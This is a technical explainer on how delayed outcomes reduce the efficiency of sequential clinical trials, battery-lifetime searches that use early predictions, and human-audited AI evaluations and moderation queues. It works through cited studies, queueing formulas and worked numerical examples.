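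Adding late outcomes to a trial that wasn't designed for them creates its own problems. Whitehead's 1992 deletion method disregards the analysis that triggered the stop and calculates a new threshold as if that analysis had first taken place with the late outcomes included. A positive result then has to pass two thresholds, one to stop the trial and another when the late data arrive. If the investigators in the month-12 example required $Z$ to be at least 2.33 both times, they would get only about 27 false positives in 10,000 trials of an ineffective treatment, compared with the 100 they had allowed for. But the stricter rule would also miss real benefits. Hampson and Jennison report that with a modest pipeline, the deletion method detects fewer of them than ignoring the late outcomes altogether.

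Their own remedy for an unplanned overrun is to solve the balance equation after recruitment has ended. This gives the cholesterol investigators a critical value to compare with 2.1. The method is valid if the amount of late data does not depend on the interim result. The investigators should name it in the trial's protocol so that no one suspects they picked it after seeing the data.

With a confidence sequence, the investigators would not need a second critical value. Since its intervals all hold at once, they could calculate one at the stop and another after the late outcomes arrive. If the first interval excluded zero and the second did not, they could keep the first conclusion without raising the error rate. However, they would usually have to recruit more patients before stopping than they would with a test that has a few planned looks.

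### How fast the saving disappears

The saving in the table falls by roughly half when the delay reaches a quarter of the recruitment period, as it does in the trial with 10 recruits a month. Hampson and Jennison found about the same decline for trials with two and five analyses, which save 23.5% and 33.7% of patients when outcomes are immediate.

Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of two-arm group-sequential trials*, measured what happens when investigators use standard thresholds and keep recruiting during each look. They defined the efficiency loss as

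$$100\times\frac{\text{saving without delay}-\text{saving with delay}}{\text{saving without delay}} .$$

An invented case shows how quickly it grows. Let a trial with a single analysis need 220 patients. The investigators choose a two-stage trial with a maximum of 240 instead, hold one look after 120 outcomes, and have an even chance of stopping there. They recruit 10 patients a month:

| Delay | Patients recruited if the trial stops early | Average number of patients | Average saving | Efficiency loss |
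|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 180 | 40 | 0% |
| 6 months | 180 | 210 | 10 | 75% |
| 12 months | 240 | 240 | −20 | 150% |

The loss can exceed 100% because a trial with interim analyses needs a higher maximum sample size than a single-analysis trial. When the delay is so long that recruitment always reaches this maximum, the interim analyses save no patients, and the trial enrolls more patients than a single-analysis trial would.

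Mukherjee and colleagues studied trials with two to five stages, 24 months of recruitment and a treatment effect of half a standard deviation. With steady recruitment, a two-month delay eliminated 21% of the saving in a two-stage trial and 34% in a five-stage trial. If recruitment kept accelerating, as it may when new clinics join, the losses were 31% and 47%. Once the delay exceeded a quarter of the recruitment time, every design they tested lost at least half of its saving. The largest loss was 215%, in a five-stage trial with a delay of more than 14 months.

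Mukherjee and colleagues agree with Hampson and Jennison on the halfway point, although they counted savings differently. They calculated the loss for a treatment with exactly the benefit the trial was designed to detect, while Hampson and Jennison averaged over many effects and used thresholds chosen to minimise the number of patients. Planning for the delay seems to matter more when it is long, because Hampson and Jennison's designs still need fewer patients than a trial with no interim looks at delays where standard tests can need more.

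Mukherjee and colleagues also examined a registered trial of agomelatine for schizophrenia. The investigators planned to recruit 220 patients in seven months, but each outcome took 24 weeks. The registration doesn't give the number of stages, so Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the loss from delay for two to five stages and three kinds of stopping threshold. In every case the delay eliminated the whole saving. In the three-stage design that came closest to the planned 220 patients, the first interim analysis would come after 74 outcomes, by which time the investigators would have recruited the other 146 patients. A trial with a single analysis would have needed 214.

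Fewer or later looks can limit how much of its saving a trial loses. Three-stage trials lost up to 187% of their saving with looks at 25% and 50% of the maximum sample, but at most 125% with looks at 60% and 90%. However, Mukherjee and colleagues found cases in which a three-stage trial lost a larger percentage of its saving than a two-stage trial but still needed fewer patients, because its original saving was larger.

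### Recent studies of other adaptive trials

Trials with several arms have the same problem. Mukherjee and Wason (2025), in *Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage Trials*, simulated trials with 36 months of recruitment and up to four treatments sharing one control group. Investigators could drop individual treatments early, but more than half of the saving typically disappeared once the delay exceeded a third of the recruitment time. By contrast, TAILoR, a trial of three doses of telmisartan in people with HIV, had a six-month outcome and 29 months of recruitment. Its expected loss was only about 15% of the saving with steady recruitment, and about a third if recruitment had accelerated.

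*Evaluating the Impact of Outcome Delay on the Efficiency of Sample Size Re‐Estimation* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, September 2026) examines trials that recalculate partway through how many patients they need. A trial comparing the painkillers lumiracoxib and ibuprofen had planned for 1,020 patients. Its investigators scheduled a recalculation after 600 had completed four weeks of treatment, and about 200 more joined while they were carrying it out. Outcomes varied less than expected, so 580 patients would have been enough, but the trial had recruited 787. The recalculation was scheduled slightly too late, since 600 already exceeded the number needed, but the delay added most of the excess. Delay does little harm when the recalculation shows that a trial needs more patients than planned, because the investigators then need the patients still awaiting their outcome anyway.

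In *response-adaptive randomisation*, investigators assign more new patients to the treatments that are doing well. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) proves that its method keeps its large-sample properties when outcomes arrive late, provided that the average delay is finite. The expected number of missing outcomes stays bounded as the trial grows, so their share shrinks towards zero. For example, sixty missing outcomes would be a quarter of a 240-patient trial but 1% of a 6,000-patient trial. The theorem is therefore reassuring for very large trials, but the losses that Mukherjee and her colleagues calculated arise in trials that end before the missing share becomes small.

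### Patients saved and time saved

Delay does much less harm to the time saved. Hampson and Jennison considered an example similar to ASCLEPIOS, with one recruit a day and outcomes ready for analysis after 120 days. A trial with a single analysis would take 484 days. Their fastest design, which allows an immediate decision when the interim evidence is strong enough, would take 360 days on average, saving 124 days. If outcomes were immediate, the corresponding saving would be 123 days.

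Stopping early still saves time despite the delay, because a trial with a single analysis also has to wait for its last outcomes. In the trial with 10 recruits a month, recruiting every planned patient leads to a result at month 30. If the investigators stop at month 18, they can have a result then, or at month 24 if they wait for the outcomes of patients already recruited. Even when the delay is long enough that interim looks save few patients, those looks may still bring a useful treatment to the public months earlier.

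### Using a faster measurement

Investigators can recover some of the lost information with an early measurement that correlates with the final outcome. Suppose they also measure every patient one month after treatment. At month 12, they have both measurements for 60 patients and the early measurement alone for another 50. Hampson and Jennison estimate the treatment difference as

$$\hat\theta=D_{\text{final}}-\beta\,\bigl(D_{\text{early, finished}}-D_{\text{early, all}}\bigr),$$

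where each $D$ is a difference in averages between the two treatments. $D_{\text{final}}$ and $D_{\text{early, finished}}$ come from the 60 patients with both measurements, and $D_{\text{early, all}}$ comes from all 110 with an early one. The weight $\beta$ is the correlation between the two measurements, times the standard deviation of the final outcome, divided by that of the early one. If the 60 finished patients show an unusually large early difference, their final difference is probably too large as well, and the formula reduces it. Ma and colleagues correct outcomes with proxy scores in the same way, except that they assume the proxy's mean is already known.

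With a correlation of $\rho$, the 60 final outcomes are worth as much as

$$\frac{60}{1-\rho^2\times 50/110}$$

final outcomes on their own. This is about 77 for a correlation of 0.7 and 95 for a correlation of 0.9, so the early measurement helps a good deal only when the correlation is strong.

The method assumes that early and final measurements follow a joint normal distribution, with the same correlation and variances in both treatment groups, and that the relationship is the same for patients still awaiting their outcome as for those who have finished. It does not assume that a treatment which improves the early measurement must also improve the final outcome. Investigators use the early measurement only to help decide when to stop recruiting. They then wait for every final outcome and base the verdict on those alone, whereas in some battery tests researchers act on an early prediction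 instead of waiting.

The requirement is stricter if investigators drop a treatment because of its early results. Wason, Brocklehurst and Yap (2019) advise in *When to keep it simple* that an early outcome used this way must be highly predictive of the main one, since otherwise investigators may drop an effective treatment.

Hampson and Jennison give the example of a treatment to prevent bone fractures. The main outcome is whether a patient has a fracture within five years, and the early measurement is the change in bone density after one year. If the delay is half the time needed for full recruitment, a five-stage trial without the early measurement reduces the number of patients needed by 6.5%. Using the early measurement increases the reduction to 9.6% if its correlation with the main outcome has a magnitude of 0.7, and to 14.1% if the magnitude is 0.9.

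In practice, investigators have to estimate the variances and the correlation during the trial. In Hampson and Jennison's simulations, estimating them raised the chance of a false positive from the intended 2.5% to about 2.6% in trials of roughly 360 patients, and to as much as 3.0% in trials of about 90. Further simulations suggested that uncertainty about the variance caused the increase and that uncertainty about the correlation made almost no difference.

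### What investigators can and cannot hurry

Investigators can shorten the part of the delay that comes from handling data. In the example based on ASCLEPIOS, data cleaning takes 30 of the 120 days, and eliminating it would cut the pipeline from 120 patients to 90, but the other 90 days are part of the definition of the outcome. Hampson and Jennison also cite a plan that reduced the pipeline from 208 patients to 48 by measuring the outcome at 12 weeks rather than 26 and halving the recruitment rate. Measuring the outcome earlier changes what the trial measures, and slower recruitment postpones the final result.

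In a clinical trial, investigators cannot know in March whether a patient will be well in September, whatever procedure they use. A human audit does not have to wait for a set date, because the conversation has already taken place. Reading it may take a few minutes, and much of the delay can be time spent in a queue. Reviewers cannot read everything at once, but they can choose which pending audit to complete next.

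## Battery tests that act on early predictions

To find out how many charges a battery lasts, engineers have to charge and discharge it until it wears out, which can take months. During the test, a model can predict the battery's final lifetime from measurements of its voltage, temperature and remaining capacity. The battery studies include these early predictions in the estimate used to choose the best arm, whereas Hampson and Jennison used early measurements only to decide when to stop recruiting patients.

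### When an unfinished test counts

*Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback* (Grover, Markov and colleagues, 2018) sets out a rule for using early predictions. In its battery example, each arm is a charging protocol (a schedule of currents), and each pull tests one battery. During a test, the researcher receives partial readings, which are noisy early estimates of that battery's lifetime. She tests the protocols evenly and drops one as soon as its upper bound on lifetime falls below another's lower bound.

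Suppose that $m$ batteries on a protocol have finished, with an average lifetime of $\bar X$, and that another is still running and has given $r$ readings with an average of $\bar R$. The researcher can leave the running test out or include it:

| | Estimate | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tests only | $\bar X$ | $c(\sigma, m;\ \delta/K)$ |
| Running test included | $\dfrac{m\bar X+\bar R}{m+1}$ | $c(\sigma, m+1;\ \delta_1/K)+\dfrac{c(s, r;\ \delta_2/K)}{m+1}$ |

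Here $\sigma$ is the spread of lifetimes between batteries on the same protocol, $s$ is the noise of one reading, and $\delta_1+\delta_2=\delta$. She uses whichever interval is narrower. The second half-width has an added term because the readings may miss the running battery's final lifetime. The term is divided by $m+1$ because that battery is one of $m+1$.

Grover and colleagues take the function $c$ from a boundary by Zhao and colleagues. With the constants given in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), it is

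$$c(\sigma,n;\alpha)=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{0.6\log(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\tfrac59\log(24/\alpha)}{n}} .$$

(Grover and colleagues print $\sigma$ instead of $2\sigma$, which seems to make their intervals half as wide as they should be. It does not change which of the two is narrower.)

Take two protocols, $\delta=0.05$, a spread of 126 cycles between batteries and a noise of 106 cycles per reading. Four batteries have finished and a fifth is running. With $\delta_1=0.04$ and $\delta_2=0.01$, which is close to the best split, the half-widths are:

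| Data in the estimate | Half-width in cycles |
|---|---|
| Four finished tests | 294 |
| Four finished, one running with 1 reading | 360 |
| Four finished, one running with 10 readings | 303 |
| Four finished, one running with 30 readings | 289 |
| Four finished, one running with 100 readings | 280 |
| Five finished tests | 265 |

The researcher ignores the fifth battery after 10 readings but includes it after 30. If the first four batteries lasted 900 cycles on average and the fifth's readings average 1,000 cycles, her estimate moves from 900 to 920. When the fifth battery fails, she replaces its readings with its actual lifetime, because the readings would then only add noise.

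A running test can provide at most as much information as one more finished test, so it matters less as finished tests accumulate. In simulations, Grover and colleagues found smaller savings when the arms were so similar that telling them apart took many full pulls. In a simulated search among 40 charging protocols, accurate readings reduced the number of experiments by up to 35%, with smaller savings as the readings became noisier.

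Grover and colleagues saved far more time, 81%, when comparing settings of a program that solves optimisation problems. The program reports upper and lower limits on the answer while it runs, so the researcher can see how far off the current prediction might be. Nobody has such limits for a battery. In the battery simulation, they assumed that a predictor existed and that they knew its noise.

### What the rule assumes about the readings

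The rule requires each battery's readings to average its final value over many repetitions, so the readings for a battery that will last 900 cycles must average 900. The errors of successive readings must also be independent, which is unlikely for a battery. A cell that looks too healthy at cycle 50 will probably look too healthy at cycle 51, in which case 100 readings contain much less information than the formula assumes.

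The proof also appears to have a gap, because it accounts for the risk of misleading readings only once per protocol, even though every new test adds to that risk. Dividing $\delta_2$ among successive tests would fix this but make the intervals slightly wider. Grover and colleagues report that their procedure met its error target in all their experiments.

If the readings run 145 cycles too high, the estimate in the example is off by $145/5=29$ cycles, and more readings do not reduce this error. After 100 readings, the added term allows for an error of only 11 cycles. The 29-cycle error disappears once the fifth battery finishes.

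Grover and colleagues have a second version for readings with a constant but unknown bias. The researcher subtracts the average gap between readings and final lifetimes on the batteries that have finished, so she needs at least one finished battery. She must also add a third term to the half-width, because she knows the bias only approximately. In the example, this raises the half-width with 100 readings from 280 to about 337, above the 294 from finished tests alone. By these formulas, corrected readings cannot give a smaller half-width than finished tests alone, however many batteries have finished, unless the noise of a reading is less than half the spread between batteries, and in the example it is more than four fifths.

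### Sixteen days instead of 560

Several of the same researchers then ran a real experiment to find the ten-minute charging protocol that gives a lithium-ion battery the longest life (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020, *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*). They had 224 candidate protocols and could test 48 batteries at once. A battery counted as worn out when its capacity fell to 80% of the nominal value, which took about 40 days. Testing three batteries on every protocol would have required 672 batteries in 14 rounds, or about 560 days.

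Attia and colleagues stopped every test after 100 cycles, or about four days, and used a model to predict the battery's lifetime. After each round, an algorithm chose the next 48 protocols, favouring those with high or very uncertain estimates. It also used each result to update the estimates for similar protocols, so 117 of the 224 protocols never needed a test. Four rounds took 16 days. Shorter tests accounted for a factor of 10 in the 35-fold saving, and using 192 batteries instead of 672 accounted for the other factor of 3.5. The 16 days do not include the time earlier researchers spent running to failure the 41 batteries used to train the model.

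Noise in the predictions was a minor drawback. Attia and colleagues put the spread between batteries at 126 cycles and the prediction error at 106, which combine to $\sqrt{126^2+106^2}\approx 165$. If the predictions were unbiased, about 1.7 four-day tests would therefore give as much information as one 40-day test.

The researchers did not use the rule for unfinished tests because replacing batteries at different times would have meant opening the test chamber often, and the predictions were sensitive to temperature. They also had no stopping rule based on confidence, and ended the search after the four rounds available to them. The two best protocols then had estimated lifetimes of 1,185 and 1,183 cycles, with standard deviations of 78 and 86, so the search narrowed the candidates but did not establish which was best.

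### The check against full lifetimes

Attia and colleagues then ran nine of the protocols to failure, with five batteries on each:

| Rank among the 224 | Estimated lifetime | Actual average | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 | 890 | 295 |
| 2 | 1,183 | 912 | 271 |
| 3 | 1,174 | 884 | 290 |
| 38 | 1,103 | 755 | 348 |
| 99 | 954 | 880 | 74 |
| 154 | 876 | 870 | 6 |
| 182 | 818 | 702 | 116 |
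| 208 | 775 | 584 | 191 |
| 224 | 648 | 496 | 152 |

The predicted ranking had 33 of the 36 pairs of protocols in the right order, a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the actual ranking. The top three protocols averaged 895 cycles, compared with 728 for four protocols adapted from earlier battery research.

The estimated lifetimes were much too high. Even when the model made new predictions for the same 45 batteries from their first 100 cycles, it overestimated by 145 cycles on average. Subtracting that average from the predictions reduced the typical error from 173 cycles to 96. A uniform overestimate would not change the ranking, but the gaps between estimated and measured lifetimes in the table range from 6 to 348 cycles. The protocol ranked 38th had an estimated lifetime 227 cycles longer than the one ranked 154th, but its measured lifetime was 115 cycles shorter. Some of this is chance,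 since each measured average comes from only five batteries and the estimates for these two protocols were uncertain.

Attia and colleagues attribute the bias to ageing in storage. The cells they ran to failure had been stored up to 20 months longer than those used to train the model, and had lost some capacity. They argue that a lower starting capacity raises the prediction, but the model weights they published imply the opposite, which makes their explanation less certain. Whatever the cause, the bias could be detected only from full lifetimes. They also reported that their method needed 500 battery-hours to reach a result that required 7,700 battery-hours of random testing without predictions, but they had first used the full lifetimes to remove the average bias.

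Guaranteeing that the chosen protocol was the best would have taken far longer, so it was sensible to settle for a good one. If the true difference between the top two protocols is 22 cycles, the same as between their actual averages, separating them with the function $c$ and $\delta=0.05$ shared among 224 protocols would take about 4,800 batteries on each, all run to failure.

### Predictions that choose and predictions that conclude

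Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, distinguish between using a model to propose tests and using its predictions to compute intervals or decide when to stop. A model may propose what to test next without restriction. If all intervals and stopping decisions rely only on true results, a bad model wastes tests but cannot raise the probability of a wrong conclusion above $\delta$.

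Ma and Zhao show that a procedure can pick the wrong winner if it counts each repeated prediction as a new measurement. In their example, two candidates have true values of 0 and 1, but the model predicts 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The procedure's intervals shrink around these wrong values until they separate, and it picks the first candidate without running any experiments. Ma and Zhao allow the interval to use predictions if true results have measured their error and the interval is widened to match. The rule of Grover and colleagues meets these conditions, provided that the researcher has measured the noise and the centring rather than assumed them.

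A model's average error may not show how accurate it is on the candidates it selects. Ma and Zhao tested two models built the same way, and in a random check both overpredicted about a quarter of the candidates by more than the tolerance. When each model was used to select the candidate with the highest prediction out of 1,000, one never selected an overpredicted candidate and the other always did. Choosing the highest of many estimates favours those with the largest upward errors, which may partly explain why the predictions for the top three protocols were off by nearly 300 cycles. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend checking the candidates a model selects, and repeating the check whenever the model or the kind of candidate changes. Months of extra storage count as such a change.

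### A first reviewer's verdict

Human review can also produce partial results. Suppose a first reviewer marks each customer-service conversation as solved or unsolved within a day, and an adjudicator confirms or changes the verdict a week later. The adjudicator's verdict is the audited outcome, and the first reviewer's verdict is an early estimate of it.

A yes-or-no verdict cannot satisfy the centring assumption unless the first reviewer is always right. Any mistake makes the verdict too low when the final outcome is 1 and too high when it is 0. Subtracting a constant does not fix this. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, whether or not the assistant solved the problem, an assistant that solves 80% of problems gets a first-round score of 74%, and one that solves 68% gets 64.4%. The lead shrinks from 12 points to 9.6, even though the reviewer is equally accurate for both assistants.

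The company can instead treat first verdicts as proxy scores and correct them by the average difference between final and first verdicts, measured separately for each assistant. As with audits of the AI judge's scores, every kind of conversation needs some chance of adjudication, even when nobody disputes the first verdict.

The company also has to measure how often the two verdicts disagree, because that determines how much the first verdicts improve the estimate. For example, if the better assistant has 1,300 first verdicts and a random 400 of them have been adjudicated, the corrected estimate has the same standard error as an estimate from about 550 adjudicated cases alone when the verdicts agree 90% of the time, and about 920 when they agree 97% of the time.

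These figures assume that mistakes in different conversations are independent. If one lenient reviewer graded all 900 unadjudicated cases while stricter colleagues graded the 400 adjudicated ones, the leniency would not average out, and the measured difference would correct for the stricter reviewers' mistakes instead of the lenient reviewer's. The company would need adjudicated cases from each reviewer, and new ones whenever it changed the grading instructions.

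## A moderation queue with too few reviewers

Human audits often come back late because they wait in a queue, and social media platforms have this problem on a large scale. A classifier scores every post as it appears, and human reviewers look at a small share. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer per month. When a company evaluates its assistants, an AI judge does the classifier's job and people do the audits. Ao and colleagues note that these people, unlike the judge, are not available on demand.

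### How a backlog grows

Little's law, a theorem by John Little, connects the length of a queue to the time spent in it:

$$\text{mean backlog} \;=\; \text{requests per day}\times\text{mean wait in days}.$$

If a company requests 25 audits a day and 100 are pending on average, the mean wait is four days by Little's law. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and review times, and for any order of review. But it requires a stable queue, so requests cannot exceed review capacity in the long run.

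Suppose a company requests 50 audits a day, but its staff can complete only 40, so the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 20 days, staff have completed 800 of the 1,000 audits requested, and 200 are pending. If staff take requests in order, a new request waits $200/40=5$ days. After 100 days, the backlog is 1,000 and a new request waits 25 days.

A team with enough capacity still has a queue, because requests arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. Reviewers who are idle on a quiet morning cannot save that time for a busy afternoon. In the simplest random model, requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and the team works like a single reviewer. The mean time from request to result is then

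$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity}-\text{requests per day}}.$$

With a capacity of 60 audits a day, this gives:

| Requests per day | Share of capacity | Mean time to a result | Mean backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 0.10 days | 5 |
| 57 | 95% | 0.33 days | 19 |
| 59.4 | 99% | 1.7 days | 99 |

Increasing requests by 19%, from 50 to 59.4, makes the wait almost 17 times as long. A manager who keeps reviewers busy 99% of the time therefore gets slow audits, even though the team can keep up with the requests.

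### When a decision needs 2,000 audits

If the stopping rule needs $n$ returned audits, then the number of days to a decision is at least

$$\frac{n}{\min(\text{requests per day},\ \text{capacity})}.$$

Take $n=2{,}000$, a capacity of 40 a day and a steady flow of requests that continues until the decision:

| Requests per day | Day of the 2,000th request | Its wait | Day of the decision | Audits still pending that day |
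|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | almost none | 100 | almost none |
| 40 | 50 | almost none | 50 | almost none |
| 50 | 40 | 10 days | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 20 | 30 days | 50 | 3,000 |

Raising the audit rate brings the decision forward until requests reach 40 a day, after which it only adds pending audits. The 3,000 pending audits in the last row cost $600 at 20 cents each, and staff would need another 75 days to complete them, although none contributes to the decision.

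An accurate AI judge can reduce the number of audits the company needs, but extra scores from the judge do not make reviewers faster. In the running example, the company had 400 returned audits per assistant on Friday and needed about 1,290 per assistant without the judge. At 40 audits a day across both assistants, the remaining 1,780 would take another 45 days.

In the March version of their paper, Ao and colleagues state that late audits leave the cost unchanged and postpone the decision by at most the longest audit delay. That limit is reassuring if every audit returns within, say, a week. But in an overloaded queue, the longest delay keeps growing for as long as the evaluation runs, and the company also pays for requests that return too late to affect the decision.

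### Auditing more and deciding less

In their November revision, Ao and colleagues simulated an evaluation with a limited number of reviewers. Four arms with true means of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50 took turns handling new cases. Each case went to audit with a fixed probability of 40%, 70% or 100%. Reviewing a success took one unit of time and reviewing a failure took five, so a review took 2.6 units on average. The evaluation stopped when the intervals showed that one arm was within 0.05 of the best, or after 20,000 cases. Each arm's intervals used only the cases before its first one with a pending audit.

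The table gives the number of runs out of 200 that reached a decision. The figure in brackets is the reviewers' workload as a share of their capacity:

| Cases per unit of time | Reviewers | 40% audited | 70% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 183 (62%) | 199 (109%) | 133 (156%) |
| 0.6 | 2 | 183 (31%) | 200 (55%) | 200 (78%) |
| 1.1 | 1 | 165 (114%) | 16 (200%) | 0 (286%) |
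| 1.1 | 2 | 183 (57%) | 200 (100%) | 169 (143%) |

With one reviewer and the faster flow of cases, auditing everything never led to a decision. On average, 13,005 audits were still pending at the end, and the reviewer would have needed almost twice the length of the run to complete them. A slight overload did no visible harm, as 199 runs reached a decision at 109% of capacity, compared with 183 at 62%. With the slower flow and a 40% audit rate, the runs that failed had run out of cases, so a second reviewer made no difference.

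The backlog only partly explains the third row. In a full-length run, the reviewer completes about 7,000 audits at any of the three audit rates. At 40%, those audits and the unaudited cases among them cover about 4,370 cases per arm. At 100%, they cover about 1,750. The formula that Ao and colleagues used then gives half-widths of about 0.043 and 0.080. The test can stop only if the half-widths of the best two arms add up to roughly 0.10 or less, so it can stop at 40% but not at 100%.

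Part of this difference arises because Ao and colleagues used the same value for one setting in the formula at all three audit rates. With the best value for each rate, both half-widths would be about 0.039. That makes sense because the proxy scores in this simulation did not predict individual outcomes, so scoring more cases could not add much information. Requesting audits beyond capacity never helped in the simulation, but it might have done much less harm with better settings.

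### Which posts to send to reviewers

Lykouris and Weng designed an algorithm that takes the queue into account before it sends a post to review. It makes three decisions:

1. When a post arrives, the algorithm sees its type, meaning features such as a sensitive word, and keeps or removes the post on that basis.
2. It decides whether to add the post to the review queue.
3. It chooses which waiting post the reviewers look at next. The reviewer finds out how harmful the post really is and reverses the first decision if it was wrong.

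Each post does harm $c$ in every period it stays on the platform, where $c$ is positive for a harmful post and negative for a healthy one. Users view the post for $\ell$ periods. For posts of a given type, the platform loses an average of $\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)]$ per post per period if it keeps them all, because some are harmful, and $\mathbb{E}[\max(-c,0)]$ if it removes them all, because some are healthy. Let $r$ be the smaller of these two losses. The platform then loses an average of $r\ell$ per post without a review, and $r\min(d,\ell)$ with a review after $d$ periods.

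Platforms commonly send a post to review if its expected harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that expected harm is a poor guide to the value of a review. Suppose half the posts of one type have a harm of 0.1 and half have −0.1. The average is zero, so the type looks borderline, but $r$ is only 0.05. If another type is split equally between 2 and −1, its average is further from zero, at 0.5, but $r$ is 0.5 and a review is worth ten times as much. They also object that fixed thresholds don't change with the number of posts already waiting.

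In a simple case, one post arrives each period, and reviewers complete one every two periods on average. A post is equally likely to have a harm of 1 or −1, so $r=0.5$, and its lifetime is 10,000 periods. With no reviews, the platform loses an average of 5,000 per post. Ideally, reviewers would check half the posts immediately, reducing the average loss to 2,500. But if the platform sends every post to review, the queue grows by one post every two periods. After about 10,000 periods, a new post waits longer than its lifetime, so reviewing it prevents no loss.

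The algorithm of Lykouris and Weng, BACID, sends a post to review only if

$$\beta\, r\,\ell \;\ge\; Q,$$

where $Q$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side represents the harm of leaving the automatic decision unchecked, and the right side represents congestion. The weight $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$ for $K$ types with a longest lifetime of $\ell_{\max}$. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.01, so the platform sends a post to review if no more than 50 are waiting. Reviewed posts then wait about 100 periods, or 1% of their lifetime. With several types, reviewers take the next post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

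Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an ideal system that has the same capacity but no waiting. For the simplest version of that ideal, they prove that the average extra loss per period is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}+r_{\max}^2K\beta\,\ell_{\max}+r_{\max}K,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the average size of a post's harm, whether positive or negative. A larger $\beta$ sends more posts to review, which lowers the first term and raises the second. The chosen $\beta$ balances them. In the example, the limit is 201, compared with an extra loss of 2,500 if the platform reviews nothing. If lifetimes become 100 times longer, the balanced terms grow only tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule that stays the same over time can improve on this square-root growth in every setting.

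### Learning from late labels

BACID takes as input how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice, the platform has to learn this from completed reviews, which arrive late and cover only the posts it sent to reviewers. A common approach is to replace $r$ with an optimistic estimate, so that uncertain types get more reviews and become less uncertain.

Lykouris and Weng give an example in which this fails. Half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts have a lifetime 96 times as long. The platform knows about the text posts but has no data on videos. Because text posts have so much more total harm at stake, their queue is always longer, and reviewers never get to a video. With no reviews, the estimated average harm of a video stays at zero, and the platform keeps them all. Over $T$ periods, the chance that reviewers never see a video is at least $1-2/T$.

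To prevent this, Lykouris and Weng add a second queue with room for one post. The algorithm puts a post there if the data so far don't show whether posts of that type are harmful on average, and reviewers take it before any other. This serves a similar purpose to the minimum audit probability in PP-LUCB. The number of posts sent to this queue grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so they take up a shrinking share of review capacity.

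Another version groups types with similar review times and learns from features that many types share. Within a group, reviewers take posts in order, except for the few in the priority queue. The admission rule limits the length of the ordinary queue, and so limits how many recent labels from it are missing at any time. Without that limit, the number of missing labels could keep growing. Lykouris and Weng prove that the missing labels add a very slowly growing term to the learning error, and that this term's share of the average loss shrinks towards zero over a long run.

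Lykouris and Weng report that, in simulations with 500,000 periods and changing conditions, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion. Their model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

The goal is to make good decisions about posts. The algorithm has no stopping rule, and the theorems do not limit the chance of naming the wrong winner in a comparison. Delay also matters differently, because a review can't help a post that nobody views any more, although its label can still help with later posts. An audit of a customer-service conversation, by contrast, is as informative after a month as after a day, provided the company hasn't decided yet.

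A company could not use BACID's rule as is to choose audits for PP-LUCB, because the rule rejects posts outright when the queue is full, and PP-LUCB requires every case to have some chance of an audit. The company could instead lower the audit probability towards the minimum as the backlog grows.

### More reviewers, fewer requests or slower testing

If reviewers are overloaded, hiring is the only one of these three measures that leads to an earlier decision. With 80 audits a day instead of 40, the company gets its 2,000 results in 25 days instead of 50. In the simulation by Ao and colleagues, a second reviewer raised the number of decisions from 0 to 169 out of 200 when every case went to audit and cases arrived at the faster rate.

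Hiring brings the decision date forward much less when the team can already keep up. At 59.4 requests a day, raising capacity from 60 to 66 a day cuts the mean wait from 1.7 days to 0.15. But the company still needs almost 34 days to request 2,000 audits, so the decision comes only about a day and a half sooner.

Lowering the audit rate or slowing the evaluation reduces the backlog without delaying the decision, as long as reviewers stay busy. Suppose the company tests 1,000 conversations a day and audits 10%, which produces 100 requests a day for a team that can handle 40. It could audit 4% instead, or test 400 conversations a day and keep the 10% rate. Either way, it has 2,000 audits after 50 days. The first option produces 50,000 AI scores and the second 20,000. With the standard deviations used earlier, 0.3 for scores and 0.25 for residuals, the extra 30,000 scores reduce the standard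 error by about 4% and cost $300.

Testing fewer conversations therefore seems better here, unless the company has another use for the scores. A lower audit rate also has a drawback under PP-LUCB, whose printed intervals widen as the minimum audit probability falls. The simulation does not show which choice is better. Auditing everything with one reviewer led to 133 decisions at the slower flow and none at the faster one, but the slower runs lasted almost twice as long, so the reviewer had time for many more audits.

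### One label for several arms

A company can also get more information from each review. If the assistants have to identify what a customer wants, for example, the company can use a reviewer's label of the correct answer to score every assistant that handled that request. Ao and colleagues added this possibility in November.

Sharing a label between assistants works only if the label does not depend on the assistant's answer. A reviewer's verdict that assistant A solved a problem does not establish whether B solved it, and a judgment that A's reply is better than B's cannot be used to score C. The audits in the running example are verdicts on individual conversations, so the company could not share them.

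In the simplest case, two assistants each need the same number of labels, and their results on a case are independent. To get one result for each assistant, separate testing takes two runs and two labels, while shared testing takes two runs and one label. At one cent per run and twenty cents per label, sharing cuts the cost from 42 cents to 22, a saving of 48%.

Ao and colleagues measured smaller and larger savings in a simulation with three arms, where a run cost 1 unit and a label cost 10. They compared a method that tests one arm per case with one that can test several:

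| Results of different arms on the same case | Labels, one arm per case | Labels, shared | Saving in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 434 | 373 | 11% |
| Correlated | 437 | 147 | 56% |

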